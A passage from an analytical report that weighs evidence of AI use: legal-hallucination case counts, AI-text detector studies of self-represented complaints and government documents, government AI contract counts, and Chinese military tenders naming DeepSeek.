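Opinions are an even worse guide to who uses AI. Most of the 135 on intellectual property are about who owns a technology or the material that went into it. In some consumer cases, the complaint is that the defendant exaggerated its AI or may not have had any. The court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Click Profit*, for example, found that the defendants had made false or unsubstantiated claims about using AI to pick profitable products. Of the 342 opinions that are not about legal proceedings, 136 never specify what kind of AI was involved.

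By contrast, most of the 217 opinions on AI in legal proceedings concern someone who submitted AI-written text to the court, so the judge is writing about that use of AI.

### Invented citations

These filings often come to light because a chatbot has cited a case that does not exist. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has been collecting court decisions about such "hallucinations" from around the world since April 2025 in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without lawyers.

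A case enters this database only if someone uses AI, the AI invents something, and the user misses it. The other side or the judge must then notice, the judge must mention it in a decision, and Charlotin must find that decision. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easiest to get. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British count, reached 100 in October 2026 and also mixes suspected and confirmed cases. Comparing one country's count with another's would mostly measure differences in how easy their courts are to search.

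The database therefore records a particular kind of failure and leaves out careful users. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, but hardly any of that use appears in judges' decisions.

This makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure is low partly because the quarter had more than five weeks left, and decisions probably take time to turn up. But even at that pace the quarter would end at around 200, so the fall may well be real. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the count can keep falling while more people use AI to write to courts, because the software makes fewer of the mistakes that reveal its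 use.

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The number of lawsuits filed supports his view, at least for the failures that somebody catches. US federal trial courts alone receive about 38,000 civil cases a quarter, excluding prisoners' petitions. Even if all 376 cases from the third quarter had come from those courts, they would amount to about 1 percent of that total.

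### Testing the complaints themselves

To find AI use that nobody complained about, researchers have to look at the text. People without lawyers are a natural group to study, because a chatbot can do drafting for them that a lawyer would otherwise do. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined whether these litigants have been filing more cases since AI tools became widely available, and whether their complaints look as if AI had helped to write them. ("Pro se" is the legal term for representing oneself.)

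The study begins with about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the plaintiff had no lawyer in 11.33 percent of cases. Afterwards the share was 16.94 percent, and it reached 22.30 percent in the last quarter. It rose mostly because self-represented plaintiffs filed more cases, going from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while cases with lawyers fell only from 31,654 to 30,637.

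The self-represented share showed no statistically clear jump when ChatGPT came out, but it began growing by about three percentage points a year, up from less than a tenth of a point. In civil rights cases the share rose from 28.16 to 35.60 percent, while in intellectual property cases it barely changed and in immigration cases it fell.

Cohen-Sasson then took 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs from CourtListener, a free archive of court documents. The complaints came from two categories with large increases, civil rights and "other statutory", a catch-all for claims under various federal laws. They date from fiscal years 2018 to 2025, and many of them predate ChatGPT.

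The test uses three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing:

- sentences of more even length
- more of the words that chatbots favour
- a more varied vocabulary

Each complaint gets a rank for each feature, roughly on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher ranks for text that looks more like AI writing. A complaint counts as AI-flagged if its combined score is above 2.25. The paper describes this score as an average of the ranks, but a threshold of 2.25 makes sense only for a sum, since it equals three ranks of 0.75. For example, a hypothetical complaint with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would total 2.3 and be flagged. If the last rank were 0.5, the total would be 2.2 and the complaint would not be flagged.

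Plenty of people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so some old complaints also pass the threshold. The study treats them as a measure of false alarms and subtracts them:

net AI-flagged share = share above the threshold after ChatGPT − share above it before

For complaints written without a court's standard form, the result is 13.9 percent. If the three ranks were unrelated, about 7 percent of ordinary complaints would pass 2.25 by chance. A net share of 13.9 percent would then mean that about 21 percent of recent complaints were flagged, a third of them wrongly. Subtracting the baseline corrects the total but doesn't show which complaints were wrongly flagged.

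The subtraction also assumes that people's unaided writing has stayed the same. The net share is too high if the newer litigants are better educated, or if people have picked up habits from reading chatbot prose. It is too low if many people rewrote the AI's output or only asked it for advice.

Court forms help with the first problem. Many courts offer a template in which a plaintiff fills in boxes, which leaves less room for a chatbot to draft the whole document. If something unrelated to AI had changed the way everyone writes, the change should show up in the forms too. The net increase in forms was 4.3 percent, less than a third of the figure for free-form complaints. This is only a partial control, because people can also paste AI text into a box, and the template's fixed wording makes that text harder to detect. Subtracting the whole 4.3 percent as unrelated drift would reduce the estimate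 for free-form complaints to 9.6 percent, which is probably too low.

Cohen-Sasson reports four checks on the measure. The flagged share rose with ChatGPT's user numbers and with Google searches for "AI", with correlations above 0.9. These two checks are weaker than the others, because they cover only a dozen quarters and almost anything that grew steadily over those three years would show similar correlations. Each of the three features also moved in the expected direction, and the net share stayed positive at stricter and looser thresholds, ranging from 10.3 to 15.4 percent.

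The most persuasive evidence is that the features increasingly appear together. Before ChatGPT, 2.08 percent of complaints were in the top quarter on all three, about 1.3 times the rate expected if the features were unrelated. Afterwards, 8.31 percent were, or 2.6 times the expected rate. A general drift in style could make each feature more common, but a single tool that produces all three would more easily explain why they turn up in the same documents more often.

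### Higher dismissal rates, and why they don't show that AI hurts

The flagged complaints look more professional but seem to do worse. The typical one has 6.01 legal citations per thousand words, against 4.40 for unflagged complaints from the same period. Among free-form cases that have ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. More of the flagged cases also ended before the defendant had answered. The win rate was 6.4 percent for flagged cases and 8.4 percent for the rest, but the flagged figure comes from only 47 judgments, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

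Cohen-Sasson states that the design is descriptive and does not establish cause. The people whose complaints were flagged chose to write them that way, and they may differ from other litigants in ways that affect the result. Of the flagged group, 79.4 percent were appearing in the sample for the first time, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. AI may also have led people to file weak cases they would otherwise have dropped, which would raise the dismissal rate even if AI improved every complaint it was used on.

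Timing alone could also explain some of the gap in dismissals. The comparison covers only cases that have ended, and the flagged share grew over time, so flagged complaints tend to be newer. A complaint from 2025 can be in the comparison only if its case ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter, and following them for the same length of time, would help show how much of the gap is due to timing.

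The rise in filings is also hard to attribute to AI, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same moment, which leaves no comparable group without it. Visible AI drafting is too rare to account for the whole rise. If the net share of 13.9 percent held across all self-represented cases, it would amount to about 890 cases a quarter, while filings rose by about 2,270. Even if none of those 890 plaintiffs would have sued without AI, well over half of the increase would need another explanation, such as AI help that leaves no mark on the text or causes unrelated to AI.

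### A second study and its critics

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found much the same rise using overlapping court data and a different test for AI-written text. In their data, the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases stayed around 11 percent for years, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. They also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 66 of the 800 from 2023 onward. The rate rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints per year, the margin of error for the 2026 rate spans about 13 to 24 percent.

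The 18 percent figure includes complaints by lawyers, so it is not the rate among people without lawyers. The sample probably contains too many lawyers' complaints, because it comes from an archive that users of a browser extension fill as they download court papers, and those users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, as Shah and Levy think possible, the true rate across all complaints is higher. The figure is also not comparable with Cohen-Sasson's 13.9 percent, which covers different people and years and is based on a different test.

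Shah and Levy deal more carefully with unfinished cases. They compare outcomes only for cases filed at least 180 days before their data end, and count only what happened in each case's first 180 days. Among resolved self-represented cases, dismissals by judges rose from about 60 percent to 63 percent, and settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent. They conclude that outcomes are largely unchanged.

This contradicts Cohen-Sasson's finding less than it seems to. If one complaint in five is flagged, and flagged complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only 1.5 points, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's totals.

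Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the study ignores other causes, such as debt. American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would predict more defendants without lawyers, but Shah and Levy found that such cases fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, while cases with only the plaintiff unrepresented almost doubled, to 39,167. Hardship could still have pushed more people to sue without a lawyer, so these figures weaken the objection but don't refute it.

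Georgetown Law also points to the federal government's retreat from enforcement in 2025, when the consumer finance agency dropped or rolled back dozens of actions and the Justice Department's civil rights division lost most of its lawyers. People an agency would once have protected may now be suing for themselves. This explanation fits the size of the 2025 jump and the kinds of cases. But the self-represented share had already climbed from 11.4 to 14.5 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024, so the retreat can explain only the later part of the rise.

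The critique is right that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal text. Their own 800 older complaints partly fill this gap. Pangram flagged only one of them, and a detector that mistook legal prose for AI writing would have flagged more. This evidence is weaker for self-represented people, because the archive contains few of their complaints. Researchers have found that some detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and if more of these speakers are now filing, the older complaints would not reveal the problem.

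Shah and Levy call the rise "technology-driven" in their conclusion, but they don't claim to have identified a causal effect. The timing, the concentration in cases that depend on written narratives and the spread across nearly every state make it likely that AI contributed, but how much is still unknown.

Individual cases confirm that people without lawyers use chatbots in court, with very different results. A father in a cross-border custody dispute relied partly on ChatGPT to write his motions and won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). Another man used ChatGPT and Claude for a complaint that came with 50 additional filings, and Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed it, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare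 for US federal courts*. Either case could be used to support almost any argument about AI and the courts, so the statistics are useful despite their flaws.

### The same test on government documents

The method works on any body of text that goes back to before ChatGPT. Atkinson and O'Bryan applied it to 3,068 public documents from ten government or party-linked sources, four American and six Chinese. They collected documents from 2021 as a baseline and from 2024 to 25 April 2026. Pangram divides each document into passages, classifies each one, and reports the fraction of the text classified as AI-written. An average of 10 percent for a source could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every document, or all of one document in ten.

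In 2021 the averages were at or near zero for every source. By 2026 the Chinese average was 7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12) and the American average was 5 percent (1 to 11). The intervals overlap too much to show which government's writers use AI more. Each average also gives every source equal weight, so it depends heavily on which sources the researchers chose.

| Source | Documents, 2026 | Average AI-flagged text | 95% interval |
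|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary in the Chinese army's newspaper | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry, work briefings | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the US military research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register, AI-related documents | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
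| China's State Council, AI-related documents | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Chinese government portal, commentary on AI-related policy | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Chinese ministries, AI-related documents | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |
| White House science office, news | 5 | 0% | 0–0% |

Only the top four sources have intervals that exclude zero. The bottom row is among the least certain, even though it looks the most certain. The researchers computed the intervals by repeatedly redrawing documents from their own sample, and redrawing from five zeros can only produce zeros. If AI had written nearly half of the office's output, a sample of five documents would still have a 5 percent chance of containing none of it.

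Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States, because China's internet regulator and science ministry score highly for it. The evidence for this is thin. Regulations and other formal documents contain almost no AI writing in either country. The regulator's material comes from eleven sections of its website, which mix binding rules with news and commentary, and the 2026 example that Pangram scored as wholly AI-written is an article praising a new policy. The regulator's high score may therefore come mostly from publicity.

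The researchers acknowledge the detector's limits. Paraphrasing or deliberate evasion can defeat such tools, and accuracy can fall on unfamiliar kinds of text. Pangram reports good results in Chinese, but there is little independent evidence, so differences between the countries may partly reflect the detector's accuracy in each language. The detector also can't yet identify which model wrote a passage or reliably distinguish AI drafting from AI editing.

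Pangram also helped pay for the study, alongside a grant from the organisation BlueDot Impact, and gave Shah and Levy access to its software. The company has an interest in research that makes its detector look useful. The near-zero baselines are some evidence against false positives, because a detector that misclassified bureaucratic prose as AI would have flagged the documents from 2021 too. But two of the three text studies depend on the same proprietary product, and a flaw in it could affect both. Running the same documents through a competitor's detector would be a cheap way to check for one.

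The method is useful because it needs no cooperation from the government and can reach military bodies that official AI inventories leave out. Of the five levels, a high score supports "used", but only for whoever wrote the text. Most contributors to *Military Review* are serving officers and defence researchers, and the journal notes that their views are not necessarily the Army's. The journal's 10 percent is evidence that some contributors write with a chatbot, possibly at home on a personal account.

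## Tenders and contracts as evidence of what governments buy

Purchase records name the buyer, usually the supplier and the price, and sometimes the exact model. A text detector can find AI writing in an army journal, but it doesn't show whose chatbot produced the writing or who paid for it. Most purchase records date from before the system is switched on, however, so they are weaker evidence that anyone used it. Researchers can collect published tenders and awards by the thousand without going to court or filing a freedom-of-information request.

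### From tender to renewal

A purchase produces a series of documents, and the later ones are generally better evidence of use.

| Document | What it records | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Request for comments, notice of intent | A buyer is considering a purchase | Sought, but only weakly |
| Tender | The buyer has asked for bids | Sought |
| Award notice | The buyer has chosen a supplier | Bought |
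| Framework contract | Terms and prices for possible later orders | Bought, once somebody places an order |
| Order | A particular body wants a particular thing delivered | Bought |
| Authorisation to operate, licence activation | Staff may open the system, or can | Made available |
| Payment of a flat fee | The buyer has paid the supplier | Bought |
| Payment by volume | Somebody, or some program, ran queries | Used |
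| Renewal | The buyer has decided to keep paying | Bought again, and probably used |

None of these documents supports "relied on", because purchasing officials have no reason to record what staff did with an answer.

A contract award is firmer evidence than a tender, but the product may not exist yet. For example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs hired a company to develop software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. When the contract was awarded, staff had no software to use. This case comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. Because there were more than three per purchase on average, the number of contracts doesn't show how many AI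 systems the agencies bought.

Framework contracts fix terms and prices in advance so that agencies can order quickly later, and they are easy to mistake for evidence of a purchase. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the US government, reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for government-wide use. Those agreements show that agencies had a convenient way to get the three companies' chatbots, but a researcher needs a given agency's order to show that it got them that way.

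How much a payment reveals about use depends on how the supplier charges. A flat fee, like the one for CBP's Clearview licences, reveals nothing, but a bill based on volume is good evidence. For example, if an agency paid two cents a query, a bill for $6,000 would indicate 300,000 queries. But an automated process could have sent most of them without anyone reading the answers, and some contracts charge a minimum whatever the volume.

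A renewal is better evidence of use than a first award because the buyer already has some experience of the product, whereas a first award reflects only what the buyer expected. But organisations also renew software out of habit, or because nobody has checked whether staff still use it. Those reasons are less likely to explain a renewal for more licences than before. The best-known counts of government AI purchases, however, cover tenders, awards and contracts.

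### Why contract ceilings overstate spending

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted US federal AI contracts in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. They searched a commercial collection of contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They have now done this three times, with each batch starting where the previous one ended.

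| Contracts taking effect | Number | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The periods differ in length, so the raw numbers are misleading about the trend. The first two batches are almost the same size, but the first covers more than five years and the second less than two. The number of new contracts per month rose from about 7 to 24 and then to 57.

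Obligated money is what the government has legally committed to pay. Potential value is the contract ceiling, the most the government could spend under the contract. Officials have good reason to set the ceiling high, because the government pays nothing for unused room and running out means new paperwork. Suppose the army signs a five-year software contract with a ceiling of $100 million and orders $4 million of work in the first year. If it orders nothing more, a database of potential values will still list $100 million.

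Obligations have fallen sharply, from 74 percent of potential value to 8 percent, probably in part because agencies have had little time to place orders under contracts signed in 2025. Denford and colleagues also find that most of the potential value is in contracts that set the price separately for each order, where the ceiling is least informative. The same caution applies to the Defense Department's widely reported July 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies. GAO gives the ceiling as $200 million each, so the $800 million total is a limit on what the department could spend.

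The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential value, or nearly 99 percent, but contract value is a poor measure of how much federal AI use is military. The Department of Health and Human Services had 134 contracts with a combined potential value of only $138 million, and a cheap licence can serve many people. A large technology contract that mentions AI in its description counts in full, even if AI is a small part of the work.

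The method also depends on officials writing "AI" in the description. They have probably become keener to do that since 2022, so some of the growth may be a change in vocabulary. The article reports 657 Defense contracts for 2024, although the whole batch for that period contains only 489. The 657 may include the 254 from the first batch, which would leave a plausible 403, but Denford and colleagues do not explain the figure.

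The growth in obligations is still convincing. Monthly obligations rose about sevenfold between the last two batches, which a change in vocabulary can't easily explain. They support the claim that the government bought AI. Denford and colleagues conclude that the government is still experimenting, partly because 87 percent of the suppliers have only one or two contracts.

### How small errors distort a large count

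A keyword search can miss contracts that describe AI in other terms, such as "facial matching" or "predictive analytics". A language model can recognise such contracts from their descriptions, and it can read millions of them. For the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), GPT-5 classified 6,127,564 contracts from the Bank, the European Union's tender site and the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that promotes open procurement data. The published dataset contains the 17,865 contracts that GPT-5 classified as AI and that had a valid entry for the country's World Bank income group.

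That is about 0.3 percent of the total. When the thing a classifier is looking for is this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a list with many mistakes on it, because it has so many chances to be wrong about everything else. The measure that matters is precision, the share of flagged contracts that really concern AI:

precision = AI contracts flagged ÷ (AI contracts flagged + other contracts flagged)

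In this invented example, 18,300 of 6.1 million contracts (0.3 percent) concern AI, and the classifier finds 90 percent of them. The two columns differ only in how often the classifier wrongly flags a contract that does not concern AI.

| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI contracts flagged | 16,470 | 16,470 |
| Other contracts flagged | 6,082 | 30,409 |
| Total flagged | 22,552 | 46,879 |
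| Precision | 73% | 35% |

In this example, nearly two thirds of the contracts on the classifier's list would be there by mistake, even though it is right about 99.5 percent of ordinary contracts.

The Bank's description of the dataset gives no error rates, but its totals put a rough limit on how often GPT-5 wrongly flagged ordinary contracts. A rate of 0.5 percent is very unlikely, since it would have produced more than 30,000 mistakes and the dataset has only 17,865 entries. (The requirement of a valid income group removed some contracts, but it would have had to remove a great many to explain the difference.) A rate of 0.1 percent is possible, and would mean that about 6,100 entries, or roughly a third, are mistakes. At 0.01 percent, only about 600 would be.

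Such errors can also distort comparisons between countries. In another invented case, 0.6 percent of a rich country's contracts concern AI and 0.05 percent of a poor country's do, a ratio of twelve to one. The same classifier, with its 0.1 percent error rate, would flag 0.64 percent of the rich country's contracts and 0.14 percent of the poor country's. The ratio shrinks to between four and five to one because most of the poor country's flagged contracts are mistakes. For comparing income groups with this dataset, this distortion is a bigger concern than the error in the total.

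Precision is easy to measure, because a person can read a few hundred flagged contracts and count the errors. Finding out how many AI contracts the model missed is much harder. In the first example, the classifier misses 1,830 AI contracts scattered among about six million unflagged ones, so someone who read a thousand unflagged contracts at random would usually find none.

### Purchases that leave no AI tender

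Even a perfect classifier would miss AI that reaches an agency without a tender for AI. GAO distinguishes purchases that an agency directs from those that a vendor drives. In one vendor-driven case, GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor offered an added chatbot feature that GSA had not asked for. The tender for such a product may contain nothing about AI.

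Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. They described agencies getting AI through other routes, such as free pilots, grants, university partnerships, and features built into tools they already had. Central technology departments also increasingly negotiate one deal for a whole government and let individual agencies decide how to use the software, so even when a contract exists, it may name a body that never uses the system.

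The definition of AI also affects which purchases a study finds. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) interviewed city employees and defined AI for them as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, with gunshot recognition, résumé screening and ChatGPT as examples. A city can buy a gunshot detector without writing "AI" in the contract, so a study with this definition will find purchases that a keyword search for "AI" would miss.

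GAO's method suggests that AI is hard to find in purchase records. Although its auditors can get contracts that the public can't, for the civilian agencies they started with news reports and official lists of AI systems, then asked officials which of the systems involved a contract. They learned of one recent system from an agency's leaders because the public list did not include it.

Using an open-weight model may leave no purchase record, because the developer publishes the weights (the numerical values the model learned in training) for anyone to download. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military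 sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency report on the investigation. A search for contracts between Airbnb and Alibaba would therefore have found nothing, even though Airbnb was using Qwen for customer support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation jointly with the House's committee on China, concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

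### What China's military asks for

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes no list of its AI systems, and foreigners can't sue it or file freedom-of-information requests with it. But it does publish tenders, and researchers outside China rely heavily on them.

The largest studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 award notices from the same two years.

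The requests are specific. One is for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others are for tools to generate deepfakes, recognise people by their walk, recover deleted data from phones, or detect American ships and submarines. Another is for software to score the risk that phone users pose, based partly on which dangerous websites they have registered with.

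Most of the requests have small budgets, and many allow only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of trials and prototypes, and they found no request for a major weapons system. The awards are consistent with this interpretation. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 give a value, totaling $535.5 million, or an average of about $256,000. By comparison, China's reported military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year.

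Award notices are also good evidence of who the suppliers are, because their purpose is to name the winner. McFaul and colleagues mainly wanted to identify these suppliers. The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies and military research institutes. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership.

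Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests does not give a success rate, because CSET counts advance notices of planned purchases as requests, along with open tenders, and one purchase may appear more than once. Some awards from the first four months of 2023 are also missing, so McFaul and colleagues compare only the May-to-December period of each year, when awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249. They report this as a 16 percent increase, but it is 20 percent.

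Both studies define "AI-related" broadly, to include anything that may involve developing or deploying AI, hardware that could support it, and the collection or processing of data. For the award notices, CSET checked each title against a list of keywords and had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, classify the document. A person reviewed the cases where the two results differed. The keywords include "software", "server", "data" and "experiment", which appear in the titles of many purchases that have little to do with AI. If both methods wrongly labelled a purchase as AI-related, no person would review it.

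It is also hard to tell which requests involve AI. Requests for running and maintaining networks seldom mention an AI technique, and Probasco and colleagues write that they "erred on the side of inclusion" for cyber projects that involve collecting large amounts of data. They sensibly decline to count requests by technique or task. The figure of 9,000 is best read as the number of documents that might involve AI. It could still be lower than the true number of AI requests, because the collection contains no classified documents and CSET left out medical systems.

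Some inferences from single documents are also uncertain. One request for AI to test encryption mentions MISTY, which is probably a method that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages. That is possible, but a laboratory testing encryption would also have ordinary reasons to include older, published methods.

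### From "requested" to "deploying"

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describe several more recent requests that specify DeepSeek, a family of open-weight models from a Chinese company of the same name. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range (a network on which staff practise attack and defence) that would work with DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. Other requests involve "psychological attack" and commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

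Each of these documents supports the claim that the PLA sought an AI system. McFaul and Bresnick go further and write that their findings show the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", but later in the article they acknowledge that the documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Probasco and colleagues are more careful in the earlier CSET report, where they state that the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a workable system that the PLA adopted.

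McFaul and Bresnick mention a forthcoming CSET study of the PLA's purchases of language models, which might close some of this gap. The study was not among the newest reports on CSET's website in September 2026, but that page lists only recent work, so the study may have appeared elsewhere. For now, the claim rests on the examples in the article.

News coverage also often treats evidence that a government sought a tool as evidence that it used it. In November 2026 the two House committees reported on PLA notices that named DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models. The IANS headline said China's military had "sought" DeepSeek, and the story noted that the committees had not identified a live operation in which the military used it. Another site's version of the story, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), opens by saying the military is "actively using"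 the models, though its next sentence cites records of what the military sought.

The committees' examples come from different stages of purchasing. One, from May 2026, was only a request for comments on a plan to run four families of models on an internal network without internet access. The PLA could still change or drop the plan before asking for bids. Another, dated 10 July, was for a cyber range with DeepSeek and contains the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui notice from March 2025. The two notices may concern the same project, in which case counting both would count it twice. The second notice could also mean the first had not produced a working system.

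The PLA probably does use DeepSeek, but the best reasons for believing so come from outside the tenders. The models are free to download and run on a military's own servers, so a unit could try one without buying anything. The PLA mainly needs to buy servers and the software around the model. DeepSeek's models were spreading through Chinese companies and government offices during 2025, and it would be odd if nobody in an organisation as large as the PLA had tried one.

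*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, combines several kinds of evidence. It identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek. It also reports that companies, most of them private, won contracts to build these tools, which supports the claim that the PLA bought them. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million over six months, so even ninety documents would be only one in 50,000, though most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with computing.

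Jamestown also read Chinese military research, which is divided on DeepSeek. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise it for running on weaker Chinese chips. Others report that a smaller version sometimes gives unstable or overly aggressive suggestions for assigning targets. These papers show that military researchers have studied the models, but they don't show that troops use them. The clearest statement of use comes from a senior fighter-jet designer, who said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. His team works for a state-owned aircraft manufacturer that supplies the PLA, not for the PLA itself.

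The wording used by Recorded Future (2025), a security company, fits this evidence better because it presents the conclusions as inferences and shows how sure the company is of each. It judges that the PLA "has likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted language models for that work.

### Whether the tenders can be trusted

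Outsiders can't easily check CSET's reading of the documents. The requests in the *Wish List* study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual ones, partly because they are sensitive, though they invite readers with questions to get in touch. They compared the machine translations with the Chinese originals for the requests they analysed closely, but readers can't repeat that check or find out whether the PLA later cancelled a tender. Jamestown and the House committees also describe PLA notices that name DeepSeek, so such documents very likely exist, but these accounts don't confirm any particular quotation.

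Even a genuine tender can be misleading. An officer may add "must integrate with DeepSeek" because it is fashionable or helps get a budget approved. Some requests probably describe things that no supplier could deliver in six months. The PLA must also know by now that foreign analysts read its tenders, and it could publish a few to exaggerate its abilities or misdirect the analysts.

CSET's main argument for taking the documents seriously is that the PLA has a practical reason to be open, because it wants bids from commercial companies that have not worked with it before and who need to know what to build. Probasco and colleagues also argue that tenders are better evidence than speeches and strategy papers, because a tender is a concrete step towards acquiring the technology.

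The PLA's tenders as a whole are unlikely to be a deception. The award notices name 3,789 organisations that submitted bids, and it would be very expensive to maintain a deception that wasted the time of so many Chinese companies. Any single striking request could still be fake, since planting one would cost almost nothing, and even a sincere request may be wishful thinking. The tenders are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants AI for a wide range of tasks and is paying many companies to try, but poor evidence that a particular capability exists.

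The same distinction matters in the dispute over American chips. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for US-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. US rules restrict the export of the H100. A request from July 2024 was for supercomputer time, on the condition that the supplier could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

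Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that it doesn't need them. McFaul and Bresnick quote him and disagree. Both sides have something at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and the two researchers are arguing for tighter export controls.

The requests refute the idea that the PLA has no interest in Nvidia's chips, but not Huang's narrower point about reliance, because a laboratory can want sixteen chips for research while the armed forces avoid depending on them. Many of the documents in CSET's collection require Chinese technology, and one of the companies with the largest DeepSeek contracts in Jamestown's study builds its machines mainly on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses.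 A request for a restricted chip doesn't show that a supplier could obtain one. An award notice that named the chip would show that a supplier had promised to provide it, and a delivery or acceptance record would show that the PLA had received it.

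## Freedom-of-information releases and official AI inventories

A freedom-of-information (FOI) request can obtain records that purchase documents leave out, including the questions officials typed into a chatbot and the answers they received. In 2025 the British government released a cabinet minister's ChatGPT questions, and a reporter in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of city employees' chatbot conversations. Governments also publish lists of their AI systems without waiting for a request. These lists cover many more systems than the released files but give much less detail about how people use them.

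### How a request works

People of any nationality can request records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and its British counterpart without giving a reason, although a few US states limit their own laws to residents. The requester describes the records in writing. The agency then has to look for them, withhold or black out whatever the law exempts, and release the rest.

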